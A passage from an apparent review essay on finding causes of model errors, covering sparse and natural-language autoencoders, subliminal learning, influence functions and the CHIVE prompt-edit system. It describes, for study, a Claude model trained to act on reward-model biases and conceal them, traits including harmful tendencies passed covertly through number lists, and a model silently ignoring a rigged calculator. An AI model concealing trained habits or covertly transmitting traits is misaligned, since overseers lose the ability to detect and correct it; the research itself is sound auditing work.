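Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find the features that networks use. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. In the more realistic version, where some features were common and many were rare, the SAEs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. The best recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones, which is a drawback for error analysis because a rare feature may cause an unusual mistake.

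The researchers then compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose main parts stayed at or near their random starting values. On activations from real language models, the scores were close:

| Test | Trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well labels predict when features are active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
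| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the most successful "partly random" version, each feature's direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start, which leaves plenty of room for learning. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular concept, and a 37-degree turn can raise its similarity to that concept from about 0 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. When the directions could not move at all, the score for rebuilding activations fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

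The results for detecting concepts are more troubling. One version with directions fixed at random scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE it was compared with. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a list of tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. They present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs. For Peng's argument, this means a convincing label and a good match with the errors are not enough to accept a suggested feature.

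### False discoveries

Chance matches can be a serious problem when a researcher tests thousands of features. Suppose a researcher tests 4,050 SAE features for a link with a model's errors, and only 50 have one. At the usual 5% significance level, about 4,000 × 0.05 = 200 of the unrelated features will pass by chance. Even if all 50 linked features pass too, about 80% of the 250 discoveries will be false. Many of the 200 may have sensible labels, and people are good at inventing reasons why a label fits.

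The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so each feature must pass at 0.00125%. This leaves a small chance of any false discovery, but it can discard many real features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a less strict method that limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

The method pairs each feature with a *knockoff*, a set of random numbers constructed to have the same correlations with the other features as the original, but no connection of its own with the answer. It then trains a classifier on the features and knockoffs together. If a feature gets much more weight than its knockoff, it is probably relevant to the answer. If knockoffs often outweigh their features by a similar margin, that margin is too small to trust, and the method requires a larger one.

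Enkhbayar applied this to features that might help tell positive film reviews from negative ones in a very small language model. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 features and kept 129, aiming for no more than 10% false discoveries, or about 13 of the 129.

The paper's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow, because a feature can also fail when there are too few data or when the classifier gave the weight to a similar feature. The 10% guarantee is also less firm than it sounds, because the decoys come from a bell-shaped distribution, while SAE features are mostly zero. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the surviving features' association with the answer does not show that they cause it.

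Ablations need the same correction. Someone who switches off 20 clusters of neurons, one at a time, and reports the one that most improves the answers will usually find some improvement, even if only by chance. Choosing the cluster on one set of questions and measuring the improvement on another would remove this bias.

### A robot and two moka pots

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, used an SAE to look for signs of failure in OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They ran ten household tasks 50 times each in a simulator, and 51.6% of the runs succeeded. They trained the SAE, which had 2,048 features, on the model's activations. For each feature, they counted the successes among the 30 runs in which it was most strongly active.

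Four features tied for the worst result, with 29 failures in 30 runs. For three of them, all 30 runs came from the same task, putting two moka pots on a stove, which the robot failed 88% of the time. A feature that only recognised this task, and ranked its 50 runs at random, would have about 26 failures in its top 30, and 29 or more about 3% of the time. If 100 of the 2,048 features behaved like this, about three would reach at least 29 failures by chance. A vision-language model described one of the three as an empty arm swinging into the workspace and classed it as ordinary progress on the task.

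The fourth, feature 480, is more interesting because its top runs came from four tasks. It was highly active when the arm stayed almost still near an object, such as a moka pot that the robot had reached but could not move. But this lack of progress may be the failure itself rather than its cause. The method also favours features like this one because it scores each run by the feature's highest average over any 40 steps. Successful runs end before the 520-step limit, while failed runs always continue to it and so have more chances to reach a high score.

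The same doubt applies to the study's warning system, which predicts failure from all the SAE features together. Before the robot reached the point where it could rarely recover, the system separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 for the original activations, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. Sorting all 500 runs by each task's overall success rate alone would give an AUC of 0.70. The 0.71 and 0.70 cover different sets of runs, so they are not strictly comparable, but the system may be detecting little more than which task the robot is doing. Testing it within each task would help settle this.

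Rogers and colleagues call their features "markers of successful or failed outcomes rather than their causes", but they did not switch any of them off. Others have changed a robot's behaviour by altering individual SAE features, so the same method could be used here. Researchers could suppress feature 480 just as it begins to rise, do the same with an equally active feature as a control, and count how many more pots reach the stove.

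## An English question answered in Russian: causes that lie in the training data

Activations can show what a network was computing when it made a mistake, but not how it learned to compute that. Sometimes the cause is a fault in the training data that isn't visible in either the input or the wrong answer.

Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one English prompt that got a reply in Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", so the mention of vodka, which a reviewer could easily have blamed, was probably not the cause.

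They then used a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. The researchers also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each one, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model used it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

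This pattern suggested that the cause was in the fine-tuning data, the examples used to train a model further after it has learned from general text. If someone had translated non-English prompts into English but left the replies in their original languages, a model trained on those pairs would learn to look for small signs of the user's "real" language and answer in it. The researchers searched the data and found such examples.

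The match is convincing, but the researchers do not report retraining the model without those examples to see whether the switching stopped. They also analysed only conversations in which the model had switched, so it is unclear how often similar descriptions appear when the model replies normally in English.

### From activations to sentences and back

The tool is a *natural-language autoencoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder, it converts activations into another form and then tries to rebuild them, but the other form is text instead of a list of features. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study:

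1. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a short description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training makes the average of

‖h − ĥ(z)‖²

as small as possible, where h is the original activation, z is the description and ĥ(z) is the activation rebuilt from it. The reconstructor learns from the original activations directly. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, as training makes descriptions that lead to better copies more likely.

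To measure how good the copies are, the researchers divide this average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtract the result from 1. A score of 0 means the copies are no better than that guess, and 1 means they are perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as the copies improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the text behind each activation, which kept the later descriptions readable.

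The descriptions still contain many false details. When describing a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more reliable than claims that appeared once. So the repeated references to Russian are better evidence than any single description. But these checks compared the descriptions with the text the model was reading, so they can't confirm a claim about how the model was treating the user.

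Editing a description can test whether its content affects the model's answer. The researchers tried this with the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 also ends the second line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of the first line. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though only about half the attempts worked. The researchers don't report running this test on the Russian replies.

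### The right calculation and the wrong answer

Claude Opus 4.6 also repeatedly stated the answer to one maths problem as 48, though its calculations kept giving 24, in text that sounded more and more frustrated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "answer thrashing". *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a conflict between the model's calculation and a wrong answer to the problem that it had memorised during training.

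Unlike the marking error in the "soccer field" question, a wrong reference answer in the training data can make the model actually wrong. A reviewer who checked the reasoning line by line would find no faulty step. Changing the numbers in the problem would be a useful test, because the model would then have no memorised answer and the conflict should disappear.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already suspected wrong training answers when they applied the autoencoder to this problem, so they used it to investigate an existing idea.

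### Guessing the cause without the tool

Researchers often recommend using such tools to suggest hypotheses, because their outputs are not reliable enough to settle a question. Karvonen and colleagues object that the causes in the autoencoder paper were easy to guess. They tested this on four of its cases: the Russian reply, the wrong answer of 48, the couplet, and a rigged calculator. In the last case, the calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question.

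Karvonen and colleagues wrote a description of each behaviour that left out the cause, then asked two older Claude models for their five best explanations. Both models had finished training before the autoencoder paper appeared. Each model answered ten times per case, and a newer model judged which guess, if any, matched the published cause. The table shows in how many of the ten attempts the cause came first or among the first three:

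| Behaviour | Opus 4.1, first guess | Opus 4.1, first three | Opus 4.5, first guess | Opus 4.5, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in the wrong language | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Calculator result ignored | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rhyme planned in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Right reasoning, wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The models usually guessed the cause without seeing any activations. But the test was small, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, so they may have accidentally included hints. The rhyming case also repeated an earlier published finding, which the models may have known.

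A list of five guesses doesn't show which is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect a leading model's first 10 to 100 guesses to include a roughly correct cause for almost any odd behaviour, so they argue that choosing between guesses is the more important skill to improve. In their main experiments, the autoencoder and two other tools that read activations did not help an AI agent predict which changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

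The strongest evidence about the cause of the Russian reply came from the training data. Anyone who had access to the data and guessed the cause correctly could have searched it for English prompts with replies in other languages, without using the autoencoder. The autoencoder may have saved time by making one explanation look more likely than the others.

Karvonen and colleagues accept that such tools can help in other work, such as finding the hidden habits of a specially trained model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned from invented documents about the biases of *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to act on those biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. AI agents then had to work out why it behaved this way.

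Agents with the autoencoder could find the reason without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search the part of the data that contained the invented documents, a plain text search worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents that could search all the training data did worse than those with only that part, because they spent most of their time on the later stages of training, which were the wrong place to look.

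### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A training example that pairs an English prompt with a Russian reply is obviously faulty once someone finds it. In *subliminal learning*, however, the training examples look harmless even to a reader who knows they caused the model's behavior.

Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They found that a model can pass on a preference, or a tendency towards harmful behaviour, through number sequences, computer code or written reasoning that seems to have nothing to do with it. OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service they used for their main experiments. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, therefore repeated the animal experiment on models that anyone can download:

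1. They gave a *teacher* model a hidden instruction saying, for example, that it loved pandas and thought about them all the time.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers from 0 to 999 and collected 30,000 replies.
3. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format, and kept 10,000 of the rest.
4. They fine-tuned a *student* on these lists. The student started as a copy of the same model, without the instruction about pandas.
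5. They trained a control student in the same way on numbers from a model with no such instruction.
6. They asked both students about their favourite animal.

The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. When the teacher's instruction named Donald Trump instead of an animal, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But students trained on numbers from teachers instructed to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Ministral 8B, a French model, showed almost no effect. Preferences also transferred through lists of chess moves, though less strongly than through numbers.

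The control students make this better evidence of a cause than the Russian case, because both groups trained on number lists in the same way and only the teacher's instruction differed. But the evidence applies to the dataset as a whole and does not identify anything in it that a person could recognise.

Simple checks of the data found almost nothing. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the panda teacher's lists from ordinary ones, its AUC was 0.53. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the trait by asking language models to judge the data, or by showing a model examples in its prompt instead of training on them. The student's changed answers show that the two datasets do differ. This is consistent with an AUC of 0.53 for single lists, because very small differences can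 add up over 10,000 lists.

The student may pick up the subject of the teacher's preference but not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of answers, close to the 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and far above the original model's 8%. This did not happen with every subject. Students of teachers that hated crimson named it as their favourite colour in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% for students of teachers that loved it.

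Amjith and colleagues also found the change in generated images when they used a cat student as the part of an image generator that reads the prompt. For the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the share of images showing a cat rose by 8.9 percentage points, although the student had trained only on numbers.

### Why the starting model matters

Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect occurs only when the teacher and student start from the same model. A toy network with two weights, a and b, shows why this could be true. Suppose both weights start at 0, the network's preference for owls equals a, and the numbers it writes depend on a + b. The teacher's instruction acts like raising a to 1, so a + b also becomes 1.

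The student starts with both weights at 0 and learns only to match the teacher's numbers. Training raises both weights equally, because each affects the numbers by the same amount, and stops when a = b = 0.5. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher and has half the teacher's liking for owls. If a student were built so that its liking for owls equaled a − b, it could learn the same numbers in the same way, but its liking for owls would stay at 0.

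The argument also works for larger networks. Let Δ_T be the change from the shared starting weights to the teacher's weights, and let J record how fast each output changes with each weight. For small changes, the teacher's and student's outputs differ by about JΔ_T. One training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

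Δ_S · Δ_T = η ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

The student's first step therefore can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. This isn't guaranteed if the two models start from different weights.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to longer training, where the guarantee is weaker. The paper tests it with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A teacher network learned the digits. A student network, trained on random noise instead of pictures, learned only to copy some extra outputs of the teacher that play no part in naming digits. The student still recognised digits much better than chance, but only when the two networks had the same starting weights.

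Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between numbers and animals has any meaning. A model that prefers cats might write more nines, for example, because people say cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken links the model learned from language, but the change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. This suggests that accidental connections inside the network cause much of the effect, which would explain why a person reading the lists finds nothing.

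A shared start may not be strictly necessary, because researchers have found weak transfer between different models. Such transfer is easier in a related effect called *phantom transfer*, in which the teacher answers ordinary questions and a filter removes references to its preference. Follow-up studies found that the filtered answers still contain subtle hints, which people and language models can often spot by reading.

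### Is it an artefact of the training method?

Most of these experiments used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap way to fine-tune a model. LoRA leaves each original table of weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are two narrow tables, the *rank* r is their width, and α sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000-by-4,000 table, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

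In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that subliminal learning comes from LoRA. They trained students on 10,000 number lists at different LoRA ranks. Preferences transferred best at middle ranks and weakly or not at all at very low or high ones. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, owls and wolves, while a preference for dolphins never transferred. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

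Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depended on the *system prompt*, the standing instruction before a conversation. They trained one student to prefer wolves under Qwen's usual system prompt, which says the model is Qwen. When tested with the same prompt, the student named a wolf in 50% of its answers. This fell to 13% with an empty prompt and 20% with one saying the model was ChatGPT. In some students, applying the learned correction only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. A reviewer who tested such a model under another prompt could miss the preference.

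Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, pointing out that Nief and colleagues had used the same *learning rate*, the size of each training step, for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. Feng and colleagues reproduced the earlier pattern with the shared rate, then tuned the rate separately for each rank. The peak in the middle disappeared, and the effect fell steadily from the lowest rank to the highest.

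The amount of data also mattered. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student 3% of the time. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student and students at every rank tested acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks.

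Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with few examples and many adjustable weights can memorise the lists one by one. With more examples or fewer adjustable weights, copying whatever changed the teacher's numbers becomes the simpler solution, and the student acquires the preference as a result. Consistent with this, penalising large weight changes also strengthened the effect in high-rank students.

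These results show that LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning, though it makes the effect much easier to produce. The percentages are close to each setup's maximum, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rates that gave the strongest preferences while students still wrote sensible text. They tested students under the same default prompt as in training, so their reply does not challenge the finding about system prompts. One risk for developers is that a problem may not appear in a trial run on a small sample of data but then appear after training on the full set.

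### What tracing an answer to its training data can recover

The direct way to find out whether a training example caused an error is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the error remains. Doing this for every example would take far too much computing. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reviews a common substitute, which estimates what would happen if one example counted slightly more in training. The usual formula for the effect of example i on the model's loss on a test question is

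influence = −g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

Here g_test and g_i measure how the loss on the test question and on the example changes with each weight, and H measures how the training loss curves around the final weights. A negative value means that giving the example more weight in training would make the tested answer more likely.

If a ranking of this kind placed mismatched pairs near the top for the Russian reply, a reader would probably see the fault within minutes. Similar rankings brought up the tagged training images in Adebayo's experiments.

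Subliminal learning is harder to trace because the effect is spread over many examples. If 10,000 lists raise a preference by 50 percentage points, each contributes 0.005 points on average, and removing one would make no visible difference. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) attributes the need for so many lists to randomness in the teacher's choice of numbers. Training on new lists averages out this noise in a way that repeated training on the same lists can't.

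Even a correct ranking would only give the reader more lists of numbers. Hadley and Gultepe point out that, with subliminal data in general, someone could trace a behaviour to the right examples and still not see how the two are related. Tracing could still identify the source of the examples. If most of the influential lists came from one teacher, a developer could remove everything that teacher wrote, retrain the model, and check whether the preference disappeared. If it did, the developer would have established the cause without explaining any single list.

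Researchers who control the teacher can narrow the cause further. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes removing a single direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the training data. Students trained on that data acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the same direction to a model with no special instruction produced data that passed the trait on. According to Amjith and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues traced the effect to rare places in the lists where teachers with different traits would have chosen different numbers. Hiding those places during training removed most of the effect. Finding them requires other teachers for comparison, which a developer with an unexplained dataset may not have.

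The teacher's instruction may also be recoverable from the whole dataset. The approach in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) is to look for the instruction that would have made the original model most likely to write these lists. On average over enough data, no instruction can make the lists more likely than the one the teacher had. There are too many possible instructions to search them all, but Amjith and colleagues report that Hu and colleagues recovered a trait with an approximate search.

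Amjith and colleagues instead looked for the trait in the student. They compared its weights with those of the original model and worked out which words the changes made more likely. This identified nearly every student's trait without using the training data. The method needs the original model, and it identifies the trait but not the examples that produced it.

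## A misread line of code: testing causes by editing the prompt

Tracing a fault to its training data requires access to the data or to the model's weights. When the suspected cause is in the prompt, anyone who can run the model can change the prompt, run it again and compare the answers. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test. One of the mistakes they investigated came from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user had asked it to explain a 50-line script for a rain animation, which included this function:

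```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` produces a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and `Math.floor` rounds down to a whole number. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying and rounding gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma's replies usually described these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named `a` and `b` instead of `max` and `min`.

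The cause was in plain view. The names suggest a function that picks a number between a minimum and a maximum. Programmers usually write such a function by multiplying by max − min, which here would give exactly 2 to 9. A reviewer might well suspect the names, but could just as easily suspect that the long script had confused the model, or that the model was reluctant to point out a bug in the user's code. An AI agent therefore tried a series of edits:

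| Change to the prompt | Replies that misstated the range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| `max` and `min` become `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` changes, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` changes, to `offset` | 7% |
| They become `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| They become `range` and `offset` | 20% |
| They become `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| The function appears without the rest of the script | 93% |
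| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The user asks the model to find bugs | 43% |

The mistake was just as common without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script did not cause it. The `upper` and `lower` edit serves as a control because it changes the text in the same places as the `a` and `b` edit but uses names that still suggest limits. With `upper` and `lower`, the model still made the mistake more than half the time, so the drop to 3% was due at least partly to the meaning of the names, not just to the text changing. Changing either name alone removed most of the errors, so the mistake depends mainly on the two names appearing together.

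The investigation's report lists reluctance to point out a bug as refuted, which is too strong. Asking for bugs halved the error rate. The request may have overcome some reluctance, or it may have made the model check the arithmetic more carefully, and we can't tell which from this edit. The drop from 87% to 73% with the explanatory comment is a difference of only four replies and could be chance.

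### Rewriting whole groups of examples

Researchers have long edited single examples by hand to check an explanation. In 2019 Wu and colleagues made this practical for whole datasets with Errudite, the tool they used to replace distractors with a "#". A user writes a precise query to select a group of examples, such as questions with more than 20 tokens (words and punctuation marks), and then a rule that changes every example in the group. One rule changes "who" to "what person" wherever a verb follows. The tool can also suggest a general rule after the user edits one example.

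The precise query matters because people interpret ordinary descriptions differently. When Wu and colleagues gave the experts in their user study the same published description of an error type, the experts built groups covering from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors. *iSEA* (2022), a paper on a later tool, points out that Errudite is still limited because its users must already have a possible cause in mind.

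*TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020) extended Errudite to *relation extraction*, the task of working out how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are related, such as whether one company is a subsidiary of another. TACRED contains about 106,000 sentences for this task, labelled by crowd workers. Trained linguists first rechecked the test sentences that at least half of 49 models got wrong. They changed the labels of 49.9% of these, compared with 8.9% of a control group that most models got right. With the corrected labels, the models' average F1 score, which combines how many relations a model finds with how many of its answers are right, rose from 62.1 to 70.1.

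Annotators then named a likely cause for each of the 1,017 errors that remained in the rechecked sentences. In 109 of them, the models had chosen a relation that held for some other person or thing in the sentence. Alt and colleagues also checked all the test sentences with an extra name of the same type, including those the models got right. Four models had error rates on these sentences close to their overall rates, so the 109 errors are not enough to show that extra names confuse the models. Wu and colleagues had found much the same with BiDAF.

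Two groups did have high error rates: relations between a person and a place, and relations between two things of the same type, such as two people. Alt and colleagues deleted parts of these sentences to see what the models relied on. The table gives F1 scores for the pairs of the same type:

| Words deleted | SpanBERT | KnowBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2 | 89.4 |
| Those before the first name and after the second | 58.2 | 83.8 |
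| Those between the two names | 47.7 | 49.0 |

SpanBERT's input had placeholders in place of the two names, while KnowBERT's input kept the names, which probably explains why KnowBERT's performance dropped so little when the outer words were removed. But a person would also do worse with half the sentence missing, so a large drop is not evidence of a fault.

The paper concludes that these two groups of ambiguous relations are responsible for most of the remaining errors. This conclusion is based on the groups' error rates, because the deletions did not test ambiguity. A more direct test would be to add a phrase that makes the relation clear and check whether the errors stop.

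### An agent that looks for causes

Errudite's users choose both the errors and the explanations. Karvonen and colleagues hand both jobs to AI models in a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
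2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single answer.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator edits the prompt 5 to 15 times, one experiment at a time. The model under study answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
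4. **Verify.** A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the researchers discard weak cases.

The most thorough version of the investigation, used for evaluation, costs about $1.90. A cheaper version, with fewer edits and only 10 answers per prompt, costs about $0.90. The researchers used the cheaper version to produce 28,330 investigations for about $26,000.

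They do not treat the written explanations as correct, because many probably leave out part of the cause. Instead, they turn the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they drop the claims in between. The false claims are plausible, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying.

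The gap between 15 and 50 allows for chance variation. If a behaviour occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 answers has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. With batches of 10 answers, the standard error is about 22 points, so the training data contain more wrong labels. The starting rate also tends to be slightly too high, because CHIVE measures it on the same answers that led the investigator to flag the behaviour, and a behaviour chosen for being common in one batch will usually be a little less common in the next. Running the unedited prompt again would correct for this.

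Three filters remove weaker claims. The strictest keeps only claims with a concrete mechanism, which excludes cases such as a story's heroine changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit. Another has an agent repeat each edit and keeps the claim if the result is the same. The last removes claims whose edits changed several things at once, either because the investigator was testing several factors together or because it accidentally altered something else in a long prompt. The model that checks for such edits is not shown their results. About 90% of claims pass each of the last two filters. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained after all three, though some of the others were removed only to keep the numbers of true and false claims similar.

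Even a clean edit with a large effect can be less informative than it looks. *Sample binary causal claims*, a page of examples from the project, includes a database question where the user's code has a field called `relatedReviews`. In 22 of 30 answers, the model called it `related_reviews`, which would crash the program. The explanation was that the model converts meaningful names to the style Python programmers expect. To test this, the investigator renamed the field `xyzFooBar`, and the rate fell to 0 of 30.

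But the yes-or-no question was only whether the answer contained `related_reviews`, and a model is unlikely to write that when the field has a completely different name, so the drop would have been about the same whatever the cause. The better evidence is that the model then copied `xyzFooBar` exactly and never changed it to something like `xyz_foo_bar`. It also copied `relatedReviews` correctly when the field was of another type.

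### Three tools that did not help

If a tool can reveal why a model behaves a certain way, it should help people predict which edits will change that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with the CHIVE claims. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It did this once with the conversation alone and once with up to five uses of a tool that reads the model's activations.

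They tested sparse autoencoders, which list labelled features, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a few sentences. They also tested *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The predictor could select a passage and ask the oracle, for example, what the model was treating as the upper limit.

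The table gives AUCs for the claims about Gemma, with two other predictors for comparison:

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

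No tool improved any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with more or fewer tool uses, and without the three filters. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool also made no difference.

The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. In a sample of 479 true claims, a language model judge found an explicit causal statement in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three, or 0.6%. Reading the output for every word of the conversation, instead of just the words the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

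The tools influenced the predictor mostly by making it more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones. When the predictor finds no mention of a cause in the tool's output, it may treat that as evidence against the cause, which is a poor inference because that output rarely mentions causes at all.

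In an earlier run, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc". The user had not mentioned any channel, but "xqc" appeared once in the prompt, as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the investigator changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing xqc. The autoencoder's descriptions had misled the predictor. They were full of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a well-known name on its own.

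A human reviewer could easily make the same mistake. The default setting is visible, but few people would suspect it when another explanation seems so natural. The predictor did better without the autoencoder because it identified where the name came from.

### Why altered models are easier

These tools have worked well in *auditing games*, in which an investigator looks for a hidden habit or secret that researchers have trained into a model, such as the Claude model that added chocolate to recipes.

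Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from what the investigator has to look for. Suppose researchers train a model to keep the word "moon" secret. If activations tied to the moon appear while the model answers a question about cooking, they stand out because nothing in the prompt explains them. A simple search for concepts absent from the conversation can work well in such cases.

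No activation stands out in the `max` and `min` case, because the names are in the prompt and activations related to limits and ranges would be there even if the model gave the right answer. The investigator needs to know how those activations affect the answer, which a list of active concepts doesn't show. Success on altered models is therefore weak evidence that a tool can explain ordinary mistakes.

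The comparison has limits. The predictors could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This rules out ablations and swaps like those used on the 9.8 and 9.11 mistake. Nobody knows how high a perfect predictor would score, since some results may be impossible to predict without running the edit. All three tools also work from activations, and a method that traces how the network's weights connect a cue to an answer might do better.

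The choice of causes may also favour a predictor that only reads the conversation. Every claim began as an edit that an AI investigator thought of while reading the prompt and the answers, so a cause that no reader would suspect could enter the test only by accident. A tool would be most valuable for finding those causes. Karvonen and colleagues would probably reply that a good model can guess most causes, but this set of claims can't test that, because a model guessed the causes in it.

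### Training a model to predict its own answers

Asking the model why it made the mistake takes less work. Karvonen and colleagues found that a model's answers about itself improve with training. They showed two models their own conversations with claims from CHIVE, asked whether each prompt edit would change the behaviour, and trained them on the measured results. The models were Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model. The larger one had also carried out the investigations of its own behaviour, so it was not simply learning from a stronger model.

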